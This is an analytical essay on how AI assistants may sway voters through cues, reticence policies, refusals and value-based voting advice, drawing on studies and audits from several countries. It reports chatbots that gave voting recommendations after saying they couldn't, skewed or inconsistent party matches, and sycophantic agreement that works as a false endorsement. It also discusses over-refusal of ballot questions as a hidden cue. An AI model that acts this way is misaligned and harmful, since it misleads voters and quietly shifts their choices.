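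Politically aware people receive more political messages, but they also reject more of them because they are better at noticing when a message clashes with their values. Suppose an inattentive voter has a 10% chance of receiving an argument and a 90% chance of accepting it if she does. For a voter of average attentiveness, the chances are 50% and 60%, and for a very attentive one, they are 90% and 20%. Multiplying each pair shows that the voter of average attentiveness is the most likely to change her mind, with a 30% chance, compared with 9% for the inattentive voter and 18% for the very attentive one.

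In this model, cues are the background information that lets people see that an argument comes from the other side. Without them, people can't resist the argument on those grounds, however strong their values. Zaller treats what people tell a pollster as a rough average of whichever accepted considerations happen to be on their minds.

An assistant seems to disturb both steps. Users read its answers to questions they asked, so even someone who never watches the news is likely to receive the message. Those answers also seldom come with a party label, though labels matter when someone attaches them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the respondent's party cut its persuasive effect by 28%.

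### Party cues against policy content

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen tested the effect of party labels on 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare. They read a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. In one version the proposal was more generous than any real programme, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. In the other it was harsher than any real programme, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of eighteen months. Cohen also varied the party support, so half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed the plan, and the other half read the reverse.

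On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals gave the proposal 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Neither side reliably preferred the version that fitted its ideology, although in pilot tests liberals had preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen asked what had shaped their opinion, the students rated the influence of the proposal's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of typical Democrats' or Republicans' views at 3.25. A later study in the series suggested that a party's position sways people by changing what they think the policy would do and which values it serves.

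The result needs some discounting because Cohen chose committed partisans and dropped seven of them from the analysis. He also presented the cue with quotations from politicians on both sides, so the students saw some argument along with the party label. They paid some attention to a proposal's content, and liked it better when it went against its sponsors' reputation, as a generous plan from Republicans did.

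Something similar happens outside the laboratory. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa's *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* used two Finnish welfare reforms as a natural experiment and found that voters' views shifted in line with the measures their own parties had begun. But a policy's content can matter more than it did for Cohen's students. In a 2009 experiment, Adam Berinsky described a possible military intervention in South Korea to 4,019 American adults. Support was 12% to 22% higher when both parties were described as backing the intervention rather than opposing it. Changing the stated reasons for it and its likely casualties moved support by 5% to 12%.

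John Bullock, in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), thought that many experiments on party cues had given their subjects too little information. People can hardly weigh a policy's merits against a party's opinion if they have read only a sentence or two about the policy. In his own two experiments he supplied a fair amount of detail, which influenced people at least as much as the party cue did, and the cue did not stop them thinking about the policy. He added that people rarely have that much detail in real life. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague found that clear policy information reduced the influence of party cues, while urging people to think harder had no measurable effect.

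A party cue might also do harm by making people less receptive to arguments from the other side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. They compared the messages' effects with and without a cue that the respondent's own party leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, held the contrary position. The leader's position moved opinions, but the arguments worked about as well with the cue as without it. As an invented example, if an argument shifts people five points towards a policy when they don't know their leader's view, it still shifts them about five points when they know the leader is against it. Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, describes partisans as combining the cue and the argument as separate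 pieces of evidence.

Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis, and the result held up. Respondents did see the leaders' positions without the talking points that friendly media usually supply, and the title of *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* indicates that the setting matters too. Even so, the public does not seem to listen only to its party. An assistant's explanation can therefore reach people whose party disagrees with it, whether the explanation is good or slanted.

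### How cues mislead

James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk thought that political scientists had become too optimistic about how citizens use cues. In *Reconsidering the Rational Public* (2000), they pointed out that the mental shortcuts psychologists study are much less sensible than the ones in theories of voting. People use them automatically and without noticing, often get the wrong answer, and feel sure of it anyway. In a 2001 article with colleagues, they added that the optimistic view assumes an environment that gives citizens simple tasks and reliable cues.

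California in 1988 did not meet the conditions for a good cue. Insurers tried to hide their support for ballot measures, as Binder and colleagues note. They sent campaign money through organisations that looked like consumer groups, and the voters they fooled were worse off for it. A driver who trusted one of these groups was like the voter in the example who says 70% when the truth is 30%. Lupia himself had already shown in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991) that perfectly rational voters who lack credible cues can vote for the outcome they like least, and that wealthy interests can exploit this. He and his critics differ mostly over how often the conditions for a good cue hold.

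Cohen's students are an example of the complaint that people don't notice when they take cues. They followed their party but believed they had followed the policy's details. Someone who doesn't know she has taken a cue won't ask whether its source deserved her trust. She may find a cue from an assistant harder to notice than one from a party, because much of what works as a cue in an assistant's answers doesn't look like advice.

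### Where an assistant's answer can carry a cue

Suppose that assistants had existed in 2008 and a San Diego voter had typed: "What should I think about Proposition 7?"

The plainest cue would be a recommendation to vote yes or no. The user can at least recognize it as a recommendation and ask Lupia and McCubbins's questions about it, though she will struggle to answer some of them. She may well think the assistant is knowledgeable. But she can't name its interest in the matter as easily as she could name the power companies', and she can't easily say what it would lose by misleading her.

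An assistant that gives no verdict could still give a cue through the facts it chooses. The measure would have raised the renewable requirement to 50% by 2025, with no limit on increases in household bills. The state's Legislative Analyst thought electricity rates would probably rise in the short term but that the long-term effect was unknown. The utilities paid for most of the campaign against the measure, which cost almost $30 million, and Peter Sperling, heir to the University of Phoenix fortune, funded the campaign in favour. A short answer has room for perhaps half of these facts. The measure sounds like a climate policy if the answer opens with the 50% target, but like a tax if it opens with the bills. If the answer mentions who paid, the assistant is also passing on someone else's cue, much as the opinion leaders in Decatur did. Burnett and colleagues wanted more information of this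 sort on the ballot paper, but worried that whoever wrote it would gain too much power over the agenda. That worry also applies to anyone who writes one answer for millions of people.

Accurate descriptions of the same measure can also leave quite different impressions, depending on their wording. The official summary described an "uncertain impact on retail electricity rates", while opponents stressed that the measure put no cap on what customers might pay. "Requires" and "forces" also leave different impressions, as do "clean energy goal" and "mandate".

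An assistant can also give a cue by agreeing with the user. Suppose she had added that she was sick of the power companies, and the assistant had replied that many people shared her frustration before explaining how the measure would rein them in. She might count this as a second opinion in favour of the measure. But if the assistant would have been just as sympathetic to a user who was worried about bills, its agreement carries no information about the measure. In the worked example, an endorsement that comes equally often for good and bad measures should leave her confidence at 50%. If she mistakes it for the judgment of a source that probably shares her interests, her confidence rises to 71% because of a reply that her own remark prompted.

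Even refusing to discuss a measure may give the voter a cue, for instance that the subject is too contentious to touch, particularly if the same assistant explained the next measure on the ballot. Refusing also leaves her to rely on other cue-givers, who in this case had about $40 million to spend. Burnett and colleagues think that many people vote no as a defence when they are unsure about a complicated measure, which would help explain why over a third of those who wanted more renewable power voted against this one. If they are right, refusing to discuss ballot measures slightly helps whichever side wants to keep things as they are.

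## The case for informing users and withholding a verdict

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, would want their assistants to answer the San Diego voter in much the same way, by explaining what Proposition 7 would do, setting out the arguments on each side, and leaving the decision to her. This is called reticence, which means discussing a political question while withholding one's own verdict.

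### Why withhold a verdict?

Both companies appeal to the user's right to judge for herself. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) called forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes the aim as helping people "make up their own minds". But friends often tell each other how they are voting, and few people find it disrespectful. If an assistant should withhold its view when a friend needn't, the two must differ in some relevant way.

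One such difference is reach. A brother-in-law who misjudges a ballot measure misleads a handful of relatives, and someone else's brother-in-law may well make the opposite mistake. An assistant could make the same mistake with everyone who asks. As an illustration, if 30 million people voted, 13% of them asked the same assistant, and its verdict changed 2% of their votes, one company's product would move 78,000 votes in the same direction. Anthropic makes a related point in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. One reason it gives for Claude to be slow to act on its own judgment is that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct.

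Many political questions also depend on values, which more information doesn't settle. Two voters can agree that Proposition 7 would add $5 to their monthly bills and close the same number of gas plants, and still vote differently. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable people in a free society will go on disagreeing about values. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model can't work out from intelligence alone which tradeoffs to make between values. The company adds that training its models to obey or ignore instructions according to its own view of the social good would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An official ChatGPT position on abortion would put OpenAI in much the same role. This argument doesn't apply to questions of fact, such as whether Proposition 7 would raise bills at all.

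The companies also want people in every party to trust their products. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), people can use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want this trust, since it sells to voters of both parties, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, they found it less persuasive, and they would presumably be less willing to learn from it too. An assistant known for its verdicts might end up informing only the people who agree with them.

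### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Under the rules in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should not volunteer political opinions. If a user asks for the best case for a view, Claude should usually provide it, and well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", meaning that people who hold the view would recognize it as theirs. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, Claude should try to present several perspectives. It should be accurate and thorough, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, presumably "estate tax" rather than "death tax".

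Anthropic puts these rules into Claude's standing instructions and also trains Claude by rewarding answers that fit a set of character traits written in the first person. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another covers subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration: "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion".

The traits go further than the rules, which discourage only unsolicited opinions. Under the trait about abortion and gun control, Claude should keep its opinion to itself even when a user asks for it. Another trait is to present objective data without suggesting that the user needs to change her mindset. This is hard to reconcile with the rule on accuracy. If a user is sure crime has risen but the figures show it has fallen, giving her the figures does suggest that she should change her mind. Anthropic calls this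 training experimental and says it regularly revises the traits.

The constitution, as of May 2026, repeats most of the rules. It also includes a comparison with most professionals who deal with the public, who don't volunteer their politics, and Claude generally shouldn't either. The passage is part of a discussion of how AI could strengthen or weaken people's ability to think for themselves. Anthropic doesn't object to people relying on Claude as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust depends on how reliable Claude is. The constitution also includes a test for manipulation, which is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about.

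All of this is a default that businesses can change when they build their own products on Claude. An advocacy group could therefore offer a partisan chatbot, as long as it followed Anthropic's usage policy. In the company's own app, the aim is still the one given in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), to help people reach their own conclusions.

### What OpenAI asks of ChatGPT

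In the 2025 edition of its rules, under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI sets different approaches for different kinds of question. If someone asks whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should follow the evidence. If someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and different cultures' views without taking a stance. But if someone asks whether genocide is justified, it should clearly state that genocide is wrong. The assistant therefore stays neutral only on some questions, and OpenAI has to decide which ones.

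Within the range, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each position and divide its attention according to how widely people accept each one and how well the evidence supports it. Those two measures can conflict when a popular belief is false, and critics of false balance object to reticence in such cases.

The document includes model answers. In one, a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, and the assistant describes the revenue and the case for fairness, then the risks to investment and growth, without giving a verdict. If a user says that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change her mind, it should argue for taxes, because she requested it. In another answer, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and it replies that it is flipping an imaginary coin and has landed on yes. This is a strange way to withhold a verdict, because a user in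 a hurry might act on the "yes" even though it contains no information.

OpenAI lets only explicit instructions override objectivity. If a user complains about her landlord, ChatGPT's later answers on rent control shouldn't shift toward her view, though she can ask for the case for rent control. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, but it gives outside developers much more freedom. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction.

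OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) cites this principle as the company's commitment to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, including in political conversations. OpenAI revised the whole Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new edition is reorganized around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

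### Professionals who keep their politics to themselves

Anthropic's comparison with professionals works well for unsolicited opinions. A dentist who brings up the election during a filling takes advantage of a patient who can't reply, and the election is unrelated to the treatment. But the San Diego voter asked about politics, so people whose job is to handle disagreement are a better comparison for her case.

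A judge is an awkward model for an assistant that withholds verdicts, because she has to give one. She keeps her party politics to herself, and people accept her verdict largely because both sides argue in front of her, she gives her reasons in public, and a higher court can overrule her. In a private conversation with an assistant, only one side is present and there is no appeal. The duty to treat like cases alike still applies, so a request to defend gun control should get as much effort as a request to attack it.

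Many mediators withhold a verdict because either side may walk out if it thinks the mediator is against it. The companies make a similar argument about trust. But a mediator usually hears from both sides, and each can object if the mediator misstates its position. An assistant has to present the views of whoever is absent, and the user may be a poor judge of whether it has done so fairly.

An assistant that makes the best case for whichever view a user names resembles a British civil servant, who must serve governments of any party equally well. But civil servants withhold their opinions mainly in public. In private they tell ministers what they think of a policy, often recommend an option, and then carry out whatever the minister decides. If the user is in the minister's position, the comparison supports giving a candid verdict. However, an assistant advises millions of users, and giving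 them all the same private advice amounts to taking a public position.

The closest model is probably the teacher of controversial issues. Max Weber told academics in his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation* to keep their politics out of the lecture hall, where students have to listen and can't answer back. Under English law, schools may not promote partisan views in their teaching and are expected to present opposing views in a balanced way. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy argue in *The Political Classroom* (2015) that teachers should teach settled questions as settled and use their professional judgment about whether to share their own views on open ones.

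Weber's reason mostly doesn't apply to assistants, because their users are largely adults who chose to ask, can argue back, and can leave. Pupils can also hear one another disagree when their teacher keeps quiet, whereas a user talking privately with an assistant hears nobody else. Together, the professions support equal treatment of different views more firmly than they support silence about one's own, and the case for an assistant's silence depends mainly on how many people it reaches.

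### Do people learn from assistants?

Withholding a verdict would have little point if assistants left people misinformed. The UK government's AI Security Institute and outside researchers surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the British general election of July 2024 (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*). In the previous four weeks, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about political issues or current affairs. Not all of them were deciding how to vote, since the question covered current affairs in general. Asked to pick their sources of political information from a list, only 9% of people picked chatbots, while 54% picked television. Most of those who had used chatbots for politics thought them accurate (87%) and politically neutral (62%).

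The researchers then ran experiments with another 2,858 people. In the main experiment, 1,147 participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. The true statements came from reports by think tanks with different political leanings. Each participant researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and then rated the statements again.

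Chatbots and search both made people slightly better informed. With chatbots, agreement rose by 0.13 points for true statements and fell by 0.18 for false ones. With search, it rose by 0.08 and fell by 0.10. Chatbot users also finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search users.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search engines work equally well, which is slightly stronger than their results support. In their statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13, so either method could be moderately better.

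In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a measurable difference to what people learned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* warns that the sessions were short and covered one country and one election, and that newer models may behave differently. The study is good evidence that an assistant can inform people, but it can't show that withholding a verdict helps, because the researchers did not compare assistants that withheld a verdict with assistants that gave one.

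### The case for refusing

An assistant could also refuse to engage with a political question at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject this as a general policy. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI called refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda" that implicitly endorses the status quo. Anthropic tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, since the user may miss information or perspectives she needed.

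A company might still reasonably refuse to answer questions about a ballot measure and send voters elsewhere if it doubts that it can choose the facts fairly. Google did something like this in 2024, when its Gemini chatbot directed people with election questions to Google Search. Some errors are also hard to undo. For example, someone who goes to the wrong polling station on election day can't vote the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on outside sources for questions about voting procedures. ChatGPT takes registration deadlines and polling places from the organization Democracy Works and links to official sources, while Claude displays a banner that directs American voters to the same organization's TurboVote service.

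A voter whom an assistant turns away has to search for the answer herself, and if she was only mildly curious, she may not bother. If she does search, she loses only a couple of minutes if people learn about as much from a search engine, as the British study suggests. She may still read an AI's answer, since most search engines now display AI-generated summaries.

A refusal to discuss one measure is also more likely to act as a cue when the assistant discusses others. A company that wants its assistant to refuse should therefore have it decline to discuss a whole category, such as ballot measures, and tell people where else to look.

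### Choosing facts is already a cue

Critics of reticence can point out that an assistant influences people through the facts it selects. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it counts selective emphasis and omission as forms of steering. The problem is hard to avoid in a short answer. Suppose there are five good points in favour of a measure and five against, and the answer has room for four. Only 100 of the 210 possible selections include two points from each side, so an assistant that chose at random would give a lopsided answer more than half the time. An assistant required to choose two from each side could still set the two strongest points in favour against the two weakest points against.

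The British study gives this objection some support, because people's opinions moved without anyone giving them a verdict. Researching a topic made people agree more with progressive opinions and less with conservative ones, even though nobody had told the chatbots in the main experiment to take a side. The shift was about as large among people who used search engines, so it wasn't specific to chatbots. It might reflect what is on the web, which statements the researchers chose, or simply the facts.

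A defender of reticence can reply that some kinds of influence are worse than others. If an assistant leaves out different facts in different conversations, the effects will partly cancel out over millions of users, but the effects of a fixed verdict won't. A consistent lean in the choice of facts is more serious, but outsiders can look for it by sending the assistant opposite requests and comparing the answers, as Anthropic does in its own tests. Users can also check facts. The San Diego voter can look up whether Proposition 7 sets a 50% target, but not whether "vote yes" is right. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the chance that someone will check a claim gives a listener a reason to believe it even when she doubts the speaker's motives.

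This seems to me a good reason to prefer a reticent assistant to one that tells people how to vote, though it doesn't make the reticent one neutral.

### Users who most need a shortcut

Downs's voter doesn't want to spend an evening on a ballot measure, and a balanced summary leaves her with much of the work she was trying to avoid. Someone who follows politics for pleasure can weigh six arguments against each other, but a voter who works nights and has ten measures on her ballot may just want to know which way to vote. The British experiment doesn't show that withholding a verdict works for her, because its participants spent nearly twenty minutes researching two topics.

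An assistant that withholds its own verdict can still give a voter a shortcut by telling her where others stand. In three lines, it could tell her that the power companies oppose Proposition 7 and are paying for most of the campaign against it, and list the parties, newspapers and environmental groups on each side. In Lupia's study, Californians who knew only where the insurers stood voted much like well-informed people. The voter can also judge these sources better than she can judge the assistant, because she has a fair idea of what a power company wants.

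Endorsements won't help everyone. In Burnett and colleagues' poll, people who knew the power companies' position were no better at matching their votes to their preferences than people who knew nothing. The assistant also has to choose which endorsements to mention, which raises the selection problem again, and some voters won't recognize any of the names. Such a voter could tell the assistant what she cares about and ask which vote fits. A strictly reticent assistant would have to refuse. If it answered, it would be giving a verdict of sorts, and could make the same kinds of mistakes as voting advice tools.

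## The case for helping users vote by their own values

In 2026 Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically, and Claude linked to voter guides and described each race. In the mayoral primary, she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican. According to *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

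By then Taylor had given Claude a goal to work from, and a Pratt supporter with the same ballot would presumably have received different advice. On this view, an assistant may recommend a party or candidate as long as the recommendation follows from what the user says she values. Similarly, a financial adviser asks how much risk a client can tolerate before suggesting a fund.

Such advice can still be wrong about how to achieve its goal. The top two candidates advanced to the general election, so a vote for Bass would help keep Pratt out only if Bass was at risk of finishing behind him. If she was safely ahead, a vote for Raman would have done more. Bass and Raman both advanced.

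### Why give this kind of help?

The voters interviewed for that article mostly wanted to save time. Rikki Powers of Baltimore spent an hour on his primary ballot with Claude's help, after spending about 20 hours on his previous one. Robert Siebelink of Corona, California, faced 61 candidates for governor and filled in his whole ballot in under half an hour. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the experiment on party leaders' cues, used AI for a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked who best matched his values. Friends more involved in local politics endorsed his choices.

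Advice based on users' own values also partly avoids the risk that one company's verdict will move many votes in the same direction, because a socialist and a libertarian will get different recommendations. This works only if the assistant matches users to candidates accurately, since an error repeated with everyone would again push votes one way.

Voting advice applications compare a user's answers on policy with the parties' positions and rank the parties by how well they match. Europeans have used these tools since the 1980s, when they were paper questionnaires. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germans used the best-known one, the Wahl-O-Mat, 14.8 million times before the 2024 European election. However, users of these tools tend to be young, educated and interested in politics, so the tools mostly reach voters who need little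 help.

An assistant might reach the others. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) points out that millions of people already have one on their phones and can talk to it in ordinary language. Users can also say which issues matter to them, whereas the designers of a voting advice application choose the issues for everyone.

### How a voting advice application scores a match

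Users of the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool run by the German civic education agency bpb, answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" to 38 statements, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. The parties answer the same statements. Under the scoring rules in bpb's *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat* (2014), a party gets two points for giving the same answer as the user, one point for an answer one step away, and none for the opposite answer. The user can double a statement's points by marking it as important, or remove it from the calculation by skipping it. A party's score is its points as a share of the most it could have earned.

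Here is an invented example with three statements and two parties:

| Statement | User | Party A | Party B | Points for A | Points for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the minimum wage | Agree | Agree | Disagree | 2 | 0 |
| Build nuclear power stations | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | 0 | 2 |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | Neutral | Agree | Neutral | 1 | 2 |
| Total with equal weights | | | | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
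| Total with wages counted double | | | | 5 of 8 (63%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The user should vote for Party B if all issues count equally, but for Party A if she marks the minimum wage as important, even though her opinions are the same in both cases.

The choice of formula matters too. The Swiss tool Smartvote scores its four possible answers as 100 for "yes", 75 for "rather yes", 25 for "rather no" and 0 for "no". In an example from Smartvote (2026), a voter and a candidate differ by 100, 75, 25 and 0 points on four questions. These differences total 200 out of a possible 400, so the match is 50%.

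Suppose a voter says "yes" to all four questions. Candidate X says "yes" to three and "no" to one, while Candidate Y says "rather yes" to three and "rather no" to one. Adding up the differences gives X a match of 75% and Y a match of 62.5%. A designer could instead measure the straight-line distance, by squaring the differences, adding them and taking the square root. X would then match by 50% and Y by 57%, because this rule counts one large disagreement more heavily than several small ones. I can't see that either rule is wrong.

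*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on Smartvote's data in which small choices like these substantially changed the recommendations. Designers can also change the result by choosing which questions to ask, and candidates can change it by misreporting their positions. So an assistant isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a voting advice application. An advantage of the application is that anyone can read its rules and redo the calculation.

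### What changes when a language model does the matching

An assistant must turn a user's remarks into positions on issues, find out which parties are running and what they propose, and decide how much each issue counts. The Wahl-O-Mat's designers finish these jobs before the user arrives. The assistant usually follows no fixed formula, and because a language model generates text partly at random, the same request can produce different advice.

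In exchange, the user can explain her views to the assistant. The Wahl-O-Mat gives her no way to say "I'd like lower immigration, but not if hospitals lose their nurses", or to express a wish like Taylor's to stop Pratt. She can also ask the assistant what a statement means.

Companies discourage assistants from giving direct voting advice, with mixed success. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, though answers that drew on the user's past conversations leaned very slightly towards the user's party. But NPR got lists of candidates from four of the five chatbots it tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists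 Before Midterms* (2026). Persistence probably explains some of the difference, since the chatbots produced their lists when pushed, and Taylor also got her advice on the second attempt.

### How well do assistants match voters to parties?

Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared voting advice from ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok with the results of two established Dutch voting tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that over 56% of the chatbots' first choices were either the far-right PVV or the green-left GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports shares of 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

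Those percentages don't prove much by themselves, since two parties could suit many voters. The more damaging result is that the chatbots almost never chose the Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB or two smaller parties, even when the views they received matched one of those parties exactly.

Researchers at the University of Copenhagen found something similar in February and March 2026. They built fictitious voters from real Danish candidates' answers to a newspaper's candidate test, then asked models from several companies, including OpenAI and Google, which party each voter should choose. The university's *Researchers* reports that the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. This is hard to describe as a simple lean to the left,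 because Liberal Alliance is well to the right on economics.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, known as Liberties, ran its test before Hungary's election in April 2026. It took five sets of views that exactly matched the positions of the five parties with national lists, and gave each set to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Half the requests asked for voting advice, and half asked for a percentage match with each party. With ten repetitions of each, this made 200 answers. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gives results for the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza. These are the results for the requests for voting advice:

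| Views supplied | Assistant | Picked the matching party | Mentioned Tisza at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tisza's | ChatGPT | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Tisza's | Gemini | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Fidesz's | ChatGPT | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fidesz's | Gemini | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Tisza went on to win two-thirds of the seats. In half its answers to the Tisza profile, ChatGPT suggested the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of entering parliament. Every answer to that profile discussed parties that weren't running. ChatGPT also gave inconsistent percentages, matching one set of views to the Socialists at 25–35% on one attempt and 60–70% on another. Ten runs per cell is a small sample, but a working tool would be very unlikely to score 0 out of 10 on the country's most popular party.

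In Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Liberties also objects to the way these answers begin. The assistants often said they couldn't tell anyone how to vote, then ranked the parties anyway. Simon thinks the disclaimer may have made the advice more credible.

### Would voters have done better with the advice?

These audits compared assistants' recommendations with an ideal match. Atkinson and Saproza also compared one assistant's recommendations with how people had actually voted. They used a survey of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Respondents had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these numbers to Gemini 3 Flash, without the respondents' age, class or party, and asked which party each person should vote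 for.

They scored each party by its distance from the voter, weighted by importance:

Congruence = −Σ (importance × |voter's position − party's position|)

A score of zero means perfect agreement. If a voter puts herself at 9 on immigration and gives the issue an importance of 5, a party at 7 loses 10 points on that issue. The party positions came from a survey of political scientists.

By this measure, Gemini's choice was better than the voter's own for just over half of the sample, the same for just over a third, and worse for about 12%. The average gain was 7.84 points, which is what a voter would gain from choosing a party about a point and a half closer to them on an issue of the highest importance. The expected gain was 43% larger for the people least interested in politics than for the most interested, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

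This is the best evidence for letting assistants advise voters, but the comparison favors Gemini because it chose parties based on three issues and the researchers scored its choices on the same three. The voters had considered everything they cared about, including whether they trusted the candidate for chancellor. A voter who backed a party for its foreign policy would therefore appear to have made a mistake.

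Comparing Gemini with the formula is fairer, since both used the same three answers. They picked the same party for 68% of voters. When they differed, Gemini usually chose another party on the same side of politics. But these differences changed the parties' overall shares. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, while the formula recommended it to about 19%, and only 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended Die Linke, on the far left, to 2% of the sample, while the formula recommended it to 5%.

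The researchers also asked Gemini for a second recommendation for every voter. It named the same party in 85% of cases and gave the other voters different advice for no reason. But the totals for each party hardly changed, so chance doesn't explain the extra recommendations for the AfD.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD might appear more often in the text that Gemini learned from. That would fit Die Linke's low share, but it fits badly with Denmark, where some models never put Venstre first even though it has led many governments. They also suggest that Gemini may recommend the party that takes the strongest positions on a voter's side, rather than the party whose positions are closest to hers. That could explain the AfD and perhaps the PVV, but not Die Linke, which also takes quite strong positions. I don't think anyone has a good general explanation yet.

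### Tools built for the job

Assistants look better when they are built for elections and given reliable information. A team at Stanford and elsewhere made an AI voter guide for the 2024 American elections using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site. In a preregistered experiment, with the analysis planned in advance, they compared the guide with people's usual sources of election information among 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, people who used the guide chose candidates who better fitted their policy preferences. They also reported being more likely to vote and less hostile towards the other party, and they rated the guide as accurate and unbiased. These results are close to what defenders of value-based advice would hope for, although the team was testing its own product and its summary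 gives no effect sizes.

Zhu and colleagues built a chatbot on GPT-4o and tested it with 331 Germans in the week before the 2024 European election. Users could ask it anything, then respond to ten statements on topics they had chosen and get a ranked list of parties. They typically spent about ten minutes with it, and 39% responded to all ten statements. Most felt they understood the political landscape better, and people without a degree had about twice the odds of reporting a larger gain as those with a master's degree or higher.

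However, the study had no comparison group and didn't test what participants had learned. The sample leaned left, and 88% had already used the Wahl-O-Mat, so most participants were already reached by ordinary tools. Users further to the right were more likely to think the chatbot was biased. The chatbot relied on what GPT-4o had learned in training, with no database of party positions, so users who felt well informed might have been misinformed.

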